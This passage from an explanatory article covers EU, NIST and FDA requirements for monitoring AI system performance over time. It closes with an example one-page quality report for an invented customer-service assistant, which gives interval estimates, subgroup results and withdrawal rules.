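The European Union's AI Act contains the most specific duty to monitor quality over time. *Article 72*, in the European Commission's consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data that lets them evaluate, throughout a system's lifetime, whether it still complies with the Act. The article doesn't mention quantiles, worst periods or subgroups.

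The rules on technical documentation, which providers prepare for regulators, do mention subgroups. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the overall expected accuracy and the accuracy for specific persons or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Providers must also explain why the performance metrics are appropriate and include their plan for monitoring after release. The annex does not require them to report the tail of the distribution or to cover each group in their monitoring results.

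Most of this has yet to take effect. In July 2026, the European Union amended the dates for the requirements on high-risk systems. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date will generally be covered only if its design changes significantly. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, and could still ask for tails or subgroups in it.

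In the United States, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, 2026) is an initial public draft, and comments on it closed on 6 October 2026. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Pan and colleagues summarise the framework's four stages as stating objectives, building an evaluation for the context, applying the measurements and examining the evidence. Organisations can use the framework as needed and adapt it to their own goals, so it doesn't require anyone to report results for tails or subgroups.

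The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has so far asked for comments on how to monitor AI medical devices in use. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the September 2025 request covered performance metrics, monitoring tools, data sources and the triggers for reassessing a device, with comments due by 1 December 2025. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, so it creates no reporting duty.

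### A one-page report

Without an official format, an owner can use a template like the one below. It describes an invented assistant that answers questions for an electricity company. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Period and use | 1 to 30 September 2026; 1,000,000 requests from 200,000 customers; 92% in English, 8% in Spanish |
| Configuration | Model 3.1, prompt 42, account tool 7; new tariff file on 14 September |
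| Bad answer | Wrong, incomplete or unsafe; passing a request to staff counts as acceptable |
| Severe failure | Any account change without the customer's consent |
| Sample and grading | 200 random answers a day, 6,000 in all; staff graded each one, and a second person regraded 300 |
| Overall quality | 98.8% acceptable (98.5% to 99.0%) |
| Error budget | About 12,000 bad answers (9,500 to 15,100); the 99% target allows 10,000 |
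| Worst week | 97.8% (96.9% to 98.4%), from 14 to 20 September |
| Quality by language | English 99.0% (98.7% to 99.2%); Spanish 96.5% (94.4% to 97.8%) |
| 5% quantile across customers | Unknown, because few customers had more than one graded answer |
| Repeated runs before release | 100 tasks, five runs each; 97% of runs succeeded; all five runs succeeded on 91 tasks |
| Severe failures | None in 40,000 account changes, all checked; upper bound about 1 in 13,000 |
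| Incidents | Wrong prices from 14 September; first signal on 17 September; fixed on 20 September |
| Not yet tested | Photographs of bills, which customers can send from November |
| Rules set in August | Withdraw the assistant if the lower bound on overall quality is below 98%; suspend any language with a lower bound below 95%; stop releases if the estimate exceeds the error budget; suspend account changes after any severe failure |
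| Decision | Keep the English service; send Spanish requests to staff; release only repairs in October; grade 20 answers from each of 500 customers to estimate the missing quantile |
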